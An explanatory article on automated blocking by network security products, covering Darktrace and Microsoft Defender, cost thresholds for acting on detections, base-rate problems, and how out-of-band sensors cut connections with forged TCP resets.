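# Autonomous network response and automated blocking by security products

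## What automated response is and how it developed

Automated response is any action that a security product takes against a connection, a device or a user account based on its own detection. When most security monitoring software detects unusual activity, it sends an alert and leaves the response to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and handles incidents. A product with automated response can also cut the connection, take the computer off the network, disable the account, or restrict the computer to its usual behaviour.

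Vendors sell automated response on speed, because an intruder who starts work at two in the morning may have finished before anyone in the SOC reads the alert. The drawback is the damage that false positives can do when the product classes legitimate activity as an attack. Blocking that activity stops somebody's work, whereas a mistaken alert only wastes an analyst's time, and in a hospital or a factory the work may be urgent.

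Darktrace, a British company founded in 2013, has sold an automated response product under the names Antigena, RESPOND and now Autonomous Response. Microsoft sells a comparable feature called automatic attack disruption, and the network security company Vectra AI also sells a comparable product.

### One event in four stages

Suppose a computer in an accounts department begins copying files at two in the morning to a server that nobody in the company has contacted before. There are four stages between the first packet and any block: sensor, detection, decision and enforcement.

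The sensor is whatever records the event. On many networks, a switch sends a copy of the traffic to a monitoring appliance, which can detect, for example, that a computer has sent four gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. Software installed on the computer records other details, such as which program opened a file and under whose login.

In detection, the product uses the record to judge whether something is wrong. If the server's address or the copying tool is on a list of known attacks, that match is enough. Often neither is listed, and the product can only compare the activity with past behaviour. In this case, the computer has never sent out so much data, or sent any at this hour, and no computer like it has ever used this server. Darktrace uses the term "pattern of life" for the behaviour its models have learned as normal.

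The response decision covers whether to act, how severely, and whether a person has to approve. Detecting unusual activity isn't enough to make this decision, because the activity may be legitimate. For example, unusual copying might come from a new backup service that the IT department switched on that afternoon without telling anyone. The decision therefore also has to account for factors such as how much the machine matters and what the customer has allowed the product to do.

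Enforcement is the block itself. It can fail even when every earlier step succeeds, for instance when the product closes one connection and the program on the computer opens another.

*Intrusion Detection Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2001, uses a three-part version of this scheme, dividing a product into information sources, analysis and response. Response combines decision and enforcement, which made sense when the usual response was a pop-up window or a pager message. It makes less sense once a product can quarantine a server, because the product may be unable to enforce a good decision or may enforce a bad one. NIST also noted that timing limits the whole chain. Many early tools read log files in batches, which ruled out active response.

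Darktrace describes a similar real case in a 2018 white paper. At a hotel chain in Asia, outside servers made thousands of remote-desktop connection attempts by guessing default usernames and passwords. Some of the connections used a working account that belonged to a former employee who had just left. The intruder moved between company computers until they reached the property management system, then downloaded a large volume of data from it. When a similar volume began moving to the outside device that had opened the original connection, Darktrace's product stopped the transfer. In Darktrace's version, the block came at the last step, after the guessing and the movement between computers had succeeded. The only source for these events is the vendor, which does not name the customer or give any timings.

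### In the traffic's path, or beside it

An in-line device sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop a packet before it reaches its destination. An out-of-band device receives only a copy of the traffic. The original packets continue to their destination while the device analyses the copy, so nothing it does to the copy can stop them.

An out-of-band product therefore needs an indirect way to block. HowToNetwork's *IDS vs IPS*, a tutorial for network engineers, describes the standard method: the detection system cannot prevent the attack on its own, but it can instruct the firewall to refuse the traffic. The product can also forge a TCP reset, a packet that signals one end of a TCP connection (the ordinary kind of connection between two computers) to close it immediately. Or it can send an instruction to software on the affected computer or to the service that manages logins. All of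 these methods work only if another machine acts on the message in time.

NIST's 2001 reasons for monitoring copies of network traffic, rather than placing a device in its path, still hold up. A few well-placed passive sensors can cover a large network, are easy to add to an existing one, and don't interfere with its normal operation. If an in-line device crashes or slows down, it can stop or slow the traffic passing through it, whereas if a passive sensor crashes, the network keeps running but is unmonitored. However, NIST warned that passive sensors on a busy network may fail to process every packet, and that the single switch port supplying the copies often cannot carry all the traffic crossing the switch.

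Some products can be installed either in-line or off to the side, in "one-arm" mode. *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a Network Computing review, describes laboratory tests at Syracuse University of two early intrusion prevention boxes, from NetScreen and McAfee, each installed both ways.

### Acting alone or asking first

In autonomous mode, the product acts immediately and notifies people afterwards, while in human confirmation mode it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Darktrace uses the term "Human Confirmation Mode", and in its 2018 white paper it calls the autonomous setting "Active Mode".

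In the accounts computer example, a product in autonomous mode would try to stop the copying immediately, and an analyst would read about it in the morning. In human confirmation mode, it would send a notification to somebody's phone, and files would keep leaving until somebody woke up and approved the action, which Darktrace's app allows with one tap.

Darktrace lets customers set the mode for the whole organisation or separately for a device, a system or a group of users. Its current product page says they can also set limits by time of day and type of event. For example, a company could let the product act alone at night and keep people in charge during office hours.

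Darktrace presents human confirmation as something like a trial period. According to the same product page, many organisations start there and switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks, though Darktrace doesn't specify how many. It reports that 85% of customers deploy detection and autonomous response "in parallel", but that figure doesn't show which mode they use. Some organisations never switch, because they worry more about blocking legitimate activity than about responding too slowly to an attack.

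### From signatures and resets to Antigena

Automatic blocking is much older than Darktrace. In 2001, NIST described intrusion detection systems that injected TCP resets into an attacker's connection or reconfigured routers and firewalls to block the attacker's apparent address. In extreme situations, they could cut every connection that used particular network interfaces. Many commercial products did none of this and relied on people to read the alarm and act. Snort, a free intrusion detection program, had an optional "flexible response" plug-in that could end sessions with resets, according to O'Reilly's *Intrusion Prevention*.

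Most commercial products of the time recognised attacks by signatures, which are stored patterns of events that match a known attack. Intrusion prevention systems applied signatures in an in-line device, which could drop matching traffic instead of just reporting it. These systems spread quickly, and NIST (2007) described intrusion detection and prevention systems as essential to the security of "nearly every organization".

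Signatures suited automatic blocking because, according to NIST, they caught attacks without an overwhelming number of false alarms, but they missed any attack for which nobody had yet written a signature. Anomaly detection instead builds a profile of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can detect new attacks. NIST warned that anomaly detectors usually produced a large number of false alarms because users and networks behave unpredictably. Commercial products used the method only in limited form, mostly to spot scanning. A product that blocked traffic automatically based on such a detector would also act on its false alarms.

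Darktrace built Antigena on that combination. Darktrace (2016) announced the product on March 1 of that year, when the company had just over 200 customers, as an addition to its existing detection product, the Enterprise Immune System. The announcement used the immune system as a comparison throughout and likened Antigena to antibodies. One module would regulate access to the internet, another email and chat, and a third network connections and user permissions. The announcement said they would neutralise live threats "without requiring human intervention" and without rules or signatures. It also promised "No disruption to day-to-day activity – no false alerts".

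Darktrace gave no test, error rate or definition with that line. Taken literally, it claims perfect precision (precision is the share of a product's detections or actions that concern real attacks), so a single documented wrong block is enough to refute it. Darktrace also made the claim about the type of detection that NIST had singled out for false alarms. A more charitable reading is that wrong actions are rare and mild, which evidence can support or undermine to varying degrees.

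Antigena became generally available on April 5, 2017. Darktrace (2017) called it "the first solution to react autonomously against in-progress cyber-threats", which is hard to reconcile with the resets and firewall changes of 2001. Darktrace could fairly claim that Antigena differed in its trigger, a departure from learned behaviour, and in its range of responses. SiliconANGLE's *Security startup Darktrace introduces ‘digital antibody’ against malware* (2017) gave two examples. A worker who downloads an unusual amount from a database might lose access to it, while known malware on a desktop would lead to a full quarantine.

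In the 2017 release, the vendor also promised that Antigena "does not impact normal business operations", and supported this with customer stories. In one, an employee of a healthcare organisation opened a malicious email attachment, ransomware began encrypting data on the computer, and Antigena isolated the machine within thirty seconds, before the infection spread. Stories of correct blocks like this one, however many a vendor collects, do not show how often the product blocks the wrong thing.

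By 2018 Darktrace was treating "autonomous response" as a product category with four requirements, including that the product "doesn't cause disruption to business functions". This makes the absence of disruption part of the definition, so evidence cannot disprove it. Elsewhere, the same white paper makes the weaker claim that Antigena, Darktrace's product, avoids "needless disruption". The paper also recommends using human confirmation mode to build trust before letting the product act alone, a precaution that would make little sense if the product had no false alerts.

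### What Darktrace has called it since

Darktrace used the name Antigena for about six years, during which it expanded the product to cover more systems. A second version in 2018 added an email module and let the product work through other manufacturers' firewalls and switches. In March 2019 Darktrace announced modules for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, Office 365 email and online applications. On January 27, 2022, it extended Antigena to endpoints, the Windows, Mac and Linux computers that people work on, and described this as completing the product family.

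Darktrace replaced the name Antigena with RESPOND in 2022. AI News' *Darktrace adds 70 ML models to AI cybersecurity platform* (2022) still used the old name on March 10. By July, ChannelBuzz.ca's *Darktrace further builds out Cyber AI Loop with launch of Darktrace PREVENT* (2022) used the new one, alongside a detection product called DETECT. Darktrace's annual report for its first full year as a listed company describes RESPOND as "our autonomous response technology".

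RESPOND then ceased to be a separate product. In April 2024 Darktrace launched its ActiveAI Security Platform, with autonomous response as one of the core capabilities, and again promised to contain threats "without disrupting business operations". On August 27, Kozup (2024) announced in *Introducing ‘Defend Beyond’* that DETECT and RESPOND had become a single foundation. Customers would buy it through products named for what they protect, such as Darktrace / NETWORK, Darktrace / ENDPOINT and Darktrace / IDENTITY. The capability is now called Autonomous Response. In a Darktrace blog post of December 1, 2026, the product marketer Kellie Regan uses that name, calls the whole platform the Behavioral Defense Platform and says it protects 10,000 organisations. She writes that in several recent intrusions Autonomous Response "took or recommended action", which covers both modes.

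### Which products act automatically now

Four kinds of product can now take such actions, and they differ in what they can observe and what they can reach. Network detection and response (NDR) products watch copies of network traffic. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a computer that records its activity. Identity services manage logins. Combined suites, which vendors often call extended detection and response, join these sources together. For the accounts computer, the differences would look like this:

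| Product | What it could record | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDR | A large upload to an unfamiliar address at an odd hour | Forge resets; send instructions to a firewall, a switch or an endpoint agent |
| EDR | The program that read the files and the login it ran under | Stop the program; isolate the computer |
| Identity service | When and from where the account signed in | End the account's sessions; disable the account |
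| Combined suite | All of these, where the customer has installed every part | Any of these |

In 2001, NIST identified most of the trade-offs between network sensors and security software on individual computers. A network sensor covers many machines at once, including ones that cannot run security software, but it cannot read encrypted traffic and usually cannot determine whether an attack succeeded. Software on the computer can do both, but it has to be managed on every machine, it is poorly suited to detecting scans of the whole network, and an attacker who takes over the computer may be able to switch it off. An identity service tracks an account across machines but cannot detect what happens to files on them.

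Vendors have been working around these limits, so the categories now overlap. In April 2024 Darktrace announced built-in decryption for Windows and Mac applications, along with ways to take in traffic that other equipment had already decrypted. Darktrace started on the network, but it now also isolates computers based on its own detections by sending instructions to the agents of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint or CrowdStrike, two EDR products, when a customer has them.

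## How a product decides whether to act

Any of these products could cut off the accounts computer at two in the morning. The decision should depend on how likely the copying is to be an attack, and on whether an unchecked attack would do more harm than an interrupted backup. The basic rule can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the activity is an attack, L the loss if nobody stops the attack, and D the loss from blocking legitimate activity. Blocking an attack prevents only a share r of L, because some damage has usually happened before the block takes effect.

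If the product does nothing, the expected cost is pL. If it acts, the organisation still bears whatever loss the block came too late to avert, and it pays D when the activity turns out to be legitimate:

p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)D

Acting is cheaper when this comes to less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)D < prL, and solving for p gives the threshold:

**p > D / (D + rL)**

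Suppose an attack would cost 500,000, in any currency, and a block would avert half of that loss, so rL is 250,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop might cost 2,000 in lost work and help-desk time, which puts the threshold at 2,000 / 252,000, or 0.8%. Wrongly isolating a server that the whole company depends on might cost 400,000, which raises the threshold to 400,000 / 650,000, or 61.5%.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the right decision depends on the machine. A 10% chance of an attack is easily enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low to justify isolating the server. A product with one confidence setting for every machine will act too rarely on laptops, too often on servers, or quite possibly both.

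### Putting figures on the costs

Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, tried to build costs like these into an intrusion detection system. They scored attacks by the damage they do: 100 for taking full administrative control of a machine, 50 for gaining ordinary user access from outside, 30 for knocking a service offline, and 2 for a probe that only gathers information. They multiplied this score by the importance of the target, which ranged from 5 for a firewall to 1 for a Windows workstation. Knocking a firewall offline therefore scores 150, and doing the same to a Unix workstation, which has an importance of 2, scores 60.

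Each type of attack has a damage score and a response score. Response scores range from 5 for a simple probe to 60 for a remote takeover. The system responds only if the damage score is at least as high as the response score. A simple probe has a damage score of 2 and a response score of 5, so the system only logs it.

Lee and colleagues tested this on data from a simulated military network into which the organisers of a 1998 evaluation had injected attacks. With no response, the attacks in the test set cost 38,256 points. Detection models that responded to everything they detected reduced the total to between 27,105 and 28,255. Adding the cost rule to the same models reduced it by about another 9%, to between 24,646 and 25,776, close to the 24,046 that a perfect detector would have achieved. All the models had error rates below 0.2%. A lower error rate did not reliably mean a lower cost,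 because a slightly less accurate model may catch more of the expensive attacks.

These results are favourable partly because the experiment assumed that a correct response prevents all of the damage. The mix of attacks was also specific to that dataset, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

Their decision rule has no p in it. The system compares the two costs as if the detector had identified the attack correctly. But their accounting includes a response cost that falls due even when the block is right, and the basic threshold above omits it. Writing R for that cost and putting the probability back in gives a fuller version:

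**p > (R + D) / (D + rL)**

When R is zero, this reduces to the basic rule. R hardly matters for the laptop, but it can change the decision for the core server. Suppose isolating the server costs 400,000 in downtime whether or not an attacker is on it. Then R is 400,000 and D is zero, so the threshold becomes 400,000 / 250,000, or 160%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so isolating the server isn't worth the cost even when an attack is certain. The earlier figure of 61.5% holds only if a real attack would have taken the server offline anyway.

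*Towards a quantitative approach to attack response* (Institut Mines-Télécom, 2015) describes an index called return on response investment. The index takes the impact of the intrusion with no security measures and subtracts the combined impact of the intrusion and the response, so a response that does more harm than the attack gets a negative score.

The harm a block will do is hard to estimate because machines depend on each other. Closing a port on one server may stop a payroll program on another because of a dependency everyone had forgotten. *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (Toth and Kruegel, 2002) models a network's users, services and dependencies so that a response system can compare the available responses and pick the one that does least harm to legitimate users.

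### What the rule leaves out

The basic rule compares one action with doing nothing, but most products can choose among several actions. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes software agents that receive a different penalty for each action. The penalty for shutting down an application is the machine's full availability score, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the penalty for restricting its network connections is half that. Halving D for the core server lowers the basic threshold from 61.5% to 44%. But if the restriction also averts only half as much of the loss, the threshold returns to 61.5%. A gentler action lowers the threshold only if it reduces disruption by a larger proportion than it reduces protection.

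*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models three choices during an attack: reset the system, defend it, or wait. When the model adds no penalty for intrusion attempts themselves, the best policy is to reset if the penalty for resetting is low, defend if that penalty is high but the penalty for defending is low, and wait if both are high.

Waiting can also bring in more evidence, which the rule doesn't account for. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when most are false, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated ways of handling alarms from oilfield sensors, and a six-hour delay before deciding had the lowest expected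 cost in 113 of 144 settings. However, the simulation did not include any cost for the delay itself. Deciding at once became the better choice if each hour of an ongoing attack did damage worth more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of the total loss. For a loss of 500,000, that is 2,000 to 4,000 an hour, which an intruder copying a customer database could easily exceed.

The rule also depends on knowing p. A detector usually produces a score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be a useful estimate of p. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) fed a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases into a response simulator. When the simulator isolated a machine or account at a confidence of 0.8 or more, it took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity, such as an engineer at work during an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut this to 14 actions a day, of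 which 1.3 were wrong. On these figures, precision rose only from about 88% to 91%. If 0.95 were the true probability, about 5% of the actions would have been wrong, but the actual share was nearly twice that.

Some scores don't account for how rare attacks are, so the threshold has to. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which a false alarm takes up one minute of an analyst's time, a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime, and 1% of cases are real. Its formula includes the 1% and gives a threshold of 0.91. If the score already reflects the rarity of attacks, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09, and using 0.91 would count the rarity twice. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know which kind of score the product produces, but the interface may not make this clear. According to *Decision-Aware Trust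 Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), cost-based thresholds usually stay hidden inside the model, so analysts may see confidence scores that are statistically valid but bear little relation to the consequences of a mistake.

### Rare attacks and the base rate

Almost everything on a network is legitimate, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

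Axelsson then applies the same arithmetic to a small office with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The office's computers produce about a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It produces 18 true detections a day and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is 18 out of 1,018, or 1.8%.

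That is more than twice the laptop threshold of 0.8%, so under the basic rule the product should isolate a laptop on every detection. But no company would accept 1,000 wrong isolations a day. Axelsson's office has far fewer than 1,000 laptops, and each would go offline dozens of times a day.

The algebra is correct, but the figures going into it are wrong. The rule counts each true detection as averting a loss of 250,000, so the 18 together appear to save 4.5 million a day, against about 2 million in damage from the false ones. But the 18 records come from only two intrusions, and stopping both would avert 500,000 at most, a quarter of the damage the product would do. Spreading the loss from each intrusion over its ten records lowers L to 25,000 per record and raises the threshold to 7.4%, well above the precision of 1.8%.

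Counting events instead of records removes the double counting but doesn't fully fix the rule. Axelsson also groups the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are malicious. At the same error rates, the detector would produce about 100 false detections and 1.8 true ones a day. The rule would again favour acting, at a cost of 200,000 to avert 450,000.

This time the main problem is that L is too high. Two attacks a day at 500,000 each come to 365 million a year, which is implausible for an office of that size. Axelsson counted attempted intrusions, many of which fail or do little harm, so the average loss per attempt must be far smaller. D is too low, because 2,000 was a guess at the cost of one laptop going offline on an otherwise normal day. If a couple of dozen people suffer 100 isolations between them, nobody can cover for anyone else, the help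 desk falls behind, and somebody soon switches the product off.

The rule therefore works for a single decision with accurate inputs, but it doesn't account for how many wrong actions an organisation can tolerate in a day. An organisation needs a limit on the total as well as a threshold for each action.

One way to set such a limit is to require high precision. With 18 true detections a day, a precision of 99% allows only 0.18 false detections a day, or about one every five and a half days. The detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 1.8 in ten million, some 5,500 times lower than 0.1%. Catching more attacks barely raises precision. Even if the original detector caught all 20 malicious records instead of 18, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2%.

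Axelsson set a much lower bar than 99%. He wanted more than half of all alarms to be real, because he thought people would ignore a device that was usually wrong. Even that required a false-positive rate of around one in 100,000. Several detectors in the published results he surveyed had rates ten to a thousand times higher. Those systems were from the 1990s, but he saw no reason for the underlying problem to ease, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

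### How Microsoft combines signals

Combining several imperfect signals can give higher precision than any of them alone. Suppose a product acts only when two detectors like the one above flag the same activity, and suppose their errors are independent. Both would flag about 16 of the 20 malicious records and only one legitimate record a day, for a precision of 94%. With three detectors, false detections would drop to about one every three years, but the product would catch only between 14 and 15 of the 20 malicious records. Real detectors do worse because their errors are not independent. For example, an administrator doing emergency maintenance at midnight may set off all three.

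Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption starts with the Defender suite correlating signals from computers, logins, email and online applications into a single incident. The suite then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and contains them, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account.

*Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption* (Partyka, 2024) gives the example of a phishing attack in which the attacker's site passes the victim's login through to the real service and steals the session. Microsoft's email product records that the user clicked a link, its software on the computer records a connection to an outside address, and its login service records a risky sign-in from that same address shortly afterwards. The match is far stronger evidence than any of the three events alone, because people often click links and connect to unfamiliar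 addresses, but a user's sign-in should not normally come from the website they have just visited.

Gathering more evidence usually takes more time. Partyka also reconstructs an attack on an American logistics company in October 2022. The phishing email arrived at 1:05 p.m. The intruder signed in with a stolen session at 3:30, spent an hour reading the mailbox, and then asked the accounts payable team for an immediate payment. The SOC reset the victim's password at 6:30. Partyka marks two points where the product could have disabled the account, first on an alert about the connection to the phishing site and later on one about payment fraud. Acting on the connection would have kept the intruder out of the mailbox. By the time of the fraud, the evidence that the account was compromised was much stronger, but the intruder had already read the mail.

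Microsoft names four types of model. Graph models represent accounts, computers and addresses as points joined by links. Boosted decision trees add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions. The other two are neural networks and small language models built for the task. Microsoft trains and tunes its detectors on signals from its own products, threat intelligence, and past incidents at its customers. It doesn't specify which model makes the final decision on a containment.

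Before releasing a detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, where its verdicts can be checked without a mistake putting any customer's machine out of use. Microsoft then releases the detectors that meet its quality requirements in stages, and its staff continue to review the detectors' actions. This is a sensible way to find false positives with little disruption, although a trial on some customers' networks won't reveal every unusual but legitimate practice on the others.

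The final check is the customer's settings. Administrators can exclude particular users, devices and addresses, or set a whole group of devices to "no automated response", though Microsoft advises against doing this widely. The names of the settings can be misleading, since attack disruption can still act without anyone's approval on a group set to the "semi" automation level.

According to Microsoft, two detection engines flagged suspicious activity on a computer at the direct-selling company QNET at 09:23:20. The product decided to isolate the machine at 09:25:02 and had finished by 09:25:28, so the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds. The product had correlated the alerts and found malicious code running on a single computer, with no sign that it had spread, which made isolating that computer the natural choice.

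### What 99% leaves unknown

Microsoft says Defender has at least 99% confidence when it contains a machine or an account. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors and says the figure comes from production use. If the figure is right, at most one containment in a hundred hits something legitimate, which would be remarkable given Axelsson's arithmetic. Partyka already gave "99%+" in 2024, so the figure looks more like a standard detectors have to meet than a new measurement.

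The figure is Microsoft's own measurement. Microsoft sorts true positives from false ones using machine learning models, correlation across its products, and the judgement of its experts. The models and the correlation also feed into the decision to act. If both misclassify a software rollout as an attack, Microsoft could count the containment as correct unless an expert or a complaining customer catches the error. An outside test with independently labelled incidents would show how often this happens.

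Precision, even when measured perfectly, doesn't measure how many attacks a product misses. A product that contains 99 real attacks and wrongly isolates one legitimate machine has 99% precision whether there were 100 attacks or 10,000. The easiest way to improve precision is to raise the confidence required to act, which makes the product miss more attacks. In the language-model simulation, automatic containment at a confidence of 0.8 stopped 17 attacks, while having a person review every alert stopped 32, partly because the automatic system closed any alert that the model classed as benign. Microsoft doesn't report a miss rate with its 99% figure.

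The precision figure also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. One wrong containment in a hundred might take a salesperson offline for ten minutes or leave a hospital without its booking system. The number of errors also grows with the number of actions, so 100,000 containments across all customers could include up to 1,000 wrong ones, and these might fall mostly on a few customers with unusual software. Microsoft seems to recognise that precision isn't enough by itself. Although a precision of 99% would clear the 61.5% threshold for the core server, Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations and releases them automatically after a time. The fuller version of the rule would suggest this, since cutting off a server can do more harm than it prevents even when the detection is right.

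*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system that groups alerts into incidents for Microsoft Defender and reports that 99% of its correlations are accurate, based on customer feedback and expert investigations. This figure is easy to confuse with the earlier 99%, but it measures whether alerts belong together. Correctly grouped alerts can still describe an administrator's legitimate work.

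### When the trigger is an anomaly

Microsoft can estimate a detector's precision from past incidents. If 990 of 1,000 past occurrences of a pattern were attacks, 99% is a reasonable value for p. Often no such record exists for the new attacks that an anomaly detector like Darktrace's is meant to catch. The detector can estimate how unusual the activity is for that device, but this can be a poor proxy for how likely the activity is to be malicious.

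Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each makes a large, legitimate upload to an unfamiliar server on one day in 1,000. Across the company, this happens about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If an intruder also makes one such upload a year, the chance that any given upload is an attack is about 0.03%. A detector could correctly report the upload as "99.9% unusual" for that computer, but that figure would be useless as a value for p, the probability that the upload is an attack.

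BTW Media's analysis of Darktrace lists ordinary events that can look abnormal: a new payroll export, a plant maintenance window, an executive logging in from abroad, and a backup job that suddenly moves more data. Activity on a stolen account can look much the same. The difficult false positives involve legitimate users whose work has changed faster than the model has learned. If the model adapts too slowly, every such change produces alarms, but if it adapts too quickly, it may come to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal.

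An anomaly detector can accumulate evidence over time, an advantage that Axelsson acknowledges his arithmetic leaves out. An intruder using a stolen account for a week affects far more than ten records. The detector can also combine anomalies. An upload to an unfamiliar server, at an hour when the user never works, from a machine that scanned its neighbours the day before, is much less likely to be a backup. Microsoft uses the same method, and it has the same weakness here, since a new backup service could plausibly produce all three anomalies.

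If a product can't raise p, it can still lower D by blocking less. In the upload example, isolating the computer each time, at a cost of 2,000, would do 7.3 million of damage a year to prevent 250,000. Blocking only the upload might cost 50 in delay and annoyance. The threshold then falls to 0.02%, just below the 0.03% chance of an attack, and a year of wrong blocks would cost 182,500. The margin is thin, and it disappears if the company urgently needed one of the blocked uploads.

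## Cutting a connection with forged TCP resets

Blocking only the suspicious upload means ending one connection and leaving the rest of the accounts computer's traffic alone. An out-of-band product can attempt this by forging a TCP reset that appears to come from one end of the connection. The reset works only if it carries the right sequence number, and on a fast connection that number can change within microseconds.

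### Building the two resets

TCP numbers every byte that each end sends. Each packet carries the sequence number of its first byte and an acknowledgement number, which is the number of the next byte its sender expects from the other end. A sensor can therefore tell from a single packet how far each direction of the connection has progressed.

Suppose the accounts computer sends the outside server a packet with sequence number 1,000,000, acknowledgement number 5,000 and 1,460 bytes of data. The switch passes a copy to the sensor. Once the product decides to cut the connection, it copies the addresses and port numbers and builds two resets, one in each end's name:

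| | Packet the sensor saw | Reset to the server | Reset to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed sender | Computer | Computer | Server |
| Recipient | Server | Server | Computer |
| Sequence number | 1,000,000 | 1,001,460 | 5,000 |

The packet's data uses numbers 1,000,000 to 1,001,459, so the server should expect 1,001,460 next. The computer has just signaled that it expects 5,000.

The sensor also needs a way to send the resets. Some switch ports that supply the sensor with copies of traffic don't accept packets from it. Forcepoint's *Connecting to a switch*, a setup guide for a monitoring product, tells customers with such a switch to install a second network card for sending blocking packets.

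A product could instead forge a FIN, the packet TCP normally uses to end a connection. But a computer that receives a FIN may go on sending data, so the product would have to get both ends to accept a forged packet. With resets, only one end has to accept one, as Weaver, Sommer and Paxson point out in *Detecting Forged TCP Reset Packets* (2009). Once that end has closed the connection, it answers any further packets from the other end with genuine resets. It takes the sequence numbers for these resets from the packets it is answering, so they are normally correct.

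### What the receiver checks

Under the original TCP standard of 1981, a computer accepts a reset if the sequence number falls anywhere in its receive window, the range of bytes it is prepared to accept, starting with the next one it expects. If the server in the example has a window of 65,535 bytes, any reset numbered from 1,001,460 to 1,066,994 closes the connection. The standard allows the whole range because packets sent just before a genuine reset may have been lost.

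The leniency also helps attackers who can't see the traffic and have to guess. Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal (2010), in *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks*, worked out how many guesses they need. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequence numbers, but with a window of 32,768 bytes an attacker who knows the addresses and ports needs only 65,536 forged resets on average. Their document, known as RFC 5961 after its number in the series that contains the internet's technical standards, recommends a stricter check:

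| Sequence number of the reset | Original standard | RFC 5961 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the next byte expected | Close | Close |
| Elsewhere in the window | Close | Stay open and send a challenge |
| Outside the window | Ignore | Ignore |

Under the stricter rule, the blind attacker needs about 2.1 billion guesses on average.

The challenge is an ordinary acknowledgement that repeats the number the receiver expects next. The receiver sends it to the real other end, because the forged reset carries that end's address. If the other end still has the connection open, it treats the challenge as a duplicate and carries on. If it has already closed the connection, it replies with a genuine reset carrying exactly the right number, and the receiver closes too. A security product that gets one end to close can therefore rely on that end to reset the other, even under the new rule.

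Eric Dumazet added the challenge to Linux, with a default limit of 100 challenges a second.

RFC 5961 is a weaker obstacle to a security sensor than to a blind attacker. Ramaiah and colleagues state that their changes don't protect against an attacker on the connection's path, and a sensor that receives copies of the traffic sees much the same data. It can read the exact sequence number instead of guessing it, and it can use the receiver's challenge ACK to build a second reset. The difficulty is getting the reset to the receiver while the sequence number is still correct.

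### Why a reset arrives stale

A 1-gigabit-per-second link carries 125 million bytes a second, or 125,000 a millisecond, ignoring the small share used by packet headers. If the accounts computer is uploading at full speed and the reset arrives one millisecond after the packet it was built from, the server now expects byte 1,126,460. The reset's sequence number is 1,001,460, which is 125,000 bytes behind, so the server ignores it under either rule.

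A product can spend a minute analysing the upload and still build its resets from the newest packet it has seen. The delay that matters is the time it takes to copy that packet, build the reset and send it across the network. Weaver and colleagues describe this as a race that an out-of-band device can't avoid, since it can't hold back the real packets while its own are on the way.

The product can increase the sequence number by an estimate of the data sent in the meantime. Under the original rule, the result only has to fall within the window, and at this speed the connection moves through a 65,535-byte window in about half a millisecond. RFC 5961 requires the exact expected number, which changes about every 12 microseconds if every packet carries 1,460 bytes.

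Many tools therefore send several resets with rising sequence numbers. The free program tcpkill sends three, each one window further ahead than the last. With a window of 65,535 bytes, the three together cover any sequence number up to 131,070 bytes out of date, which is just over a millisecond at full gigabit speed. This design suits the original rule but works much less well against a computer that follows RFC 5961. Because the resets are a full window apart, only one can fall inside the window, and unless it matches exactly, the computer answers with a challenge and stays connected. To cover the same millisecond with exact matches, a tool would need about 86 resets, one for each packet boundary.

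The reset tool supplied with Bro, an intrusion detection program, can insert fake data packets between resets. Each fake packet is meant to push the receiver's expected sequence number forward, and the tool then sends a reset that matches the new number. This approach is more invasive because it puts invented bytes into the stream.

A simpler solution is to send the forged reset in the direction that carries less data. During the upload, the server sends back acknowledgements but almost no data, and acknowledgements don't use up sequence numbers. The computer therefore expects byte 5,000 from the server both at the start of the upload and a minute later. A reset sent to the computer in the server's name will match exactly, however late it arrives. The computer closes the connection, and its genuine resets then close the server's end.

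This makes a large upload one of the easier connections to cut, even at high speed. The end that is easier to reset is also inside the company's network, close to the sensor. In a large download, the reset most likely to match has to travel to the outside server. Connections that carry heavy traffic both ways are harder to reset at either end. An intruder's control channel that sits idle between commands is easy to reset at both ends.

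### Early measurements of injected resets

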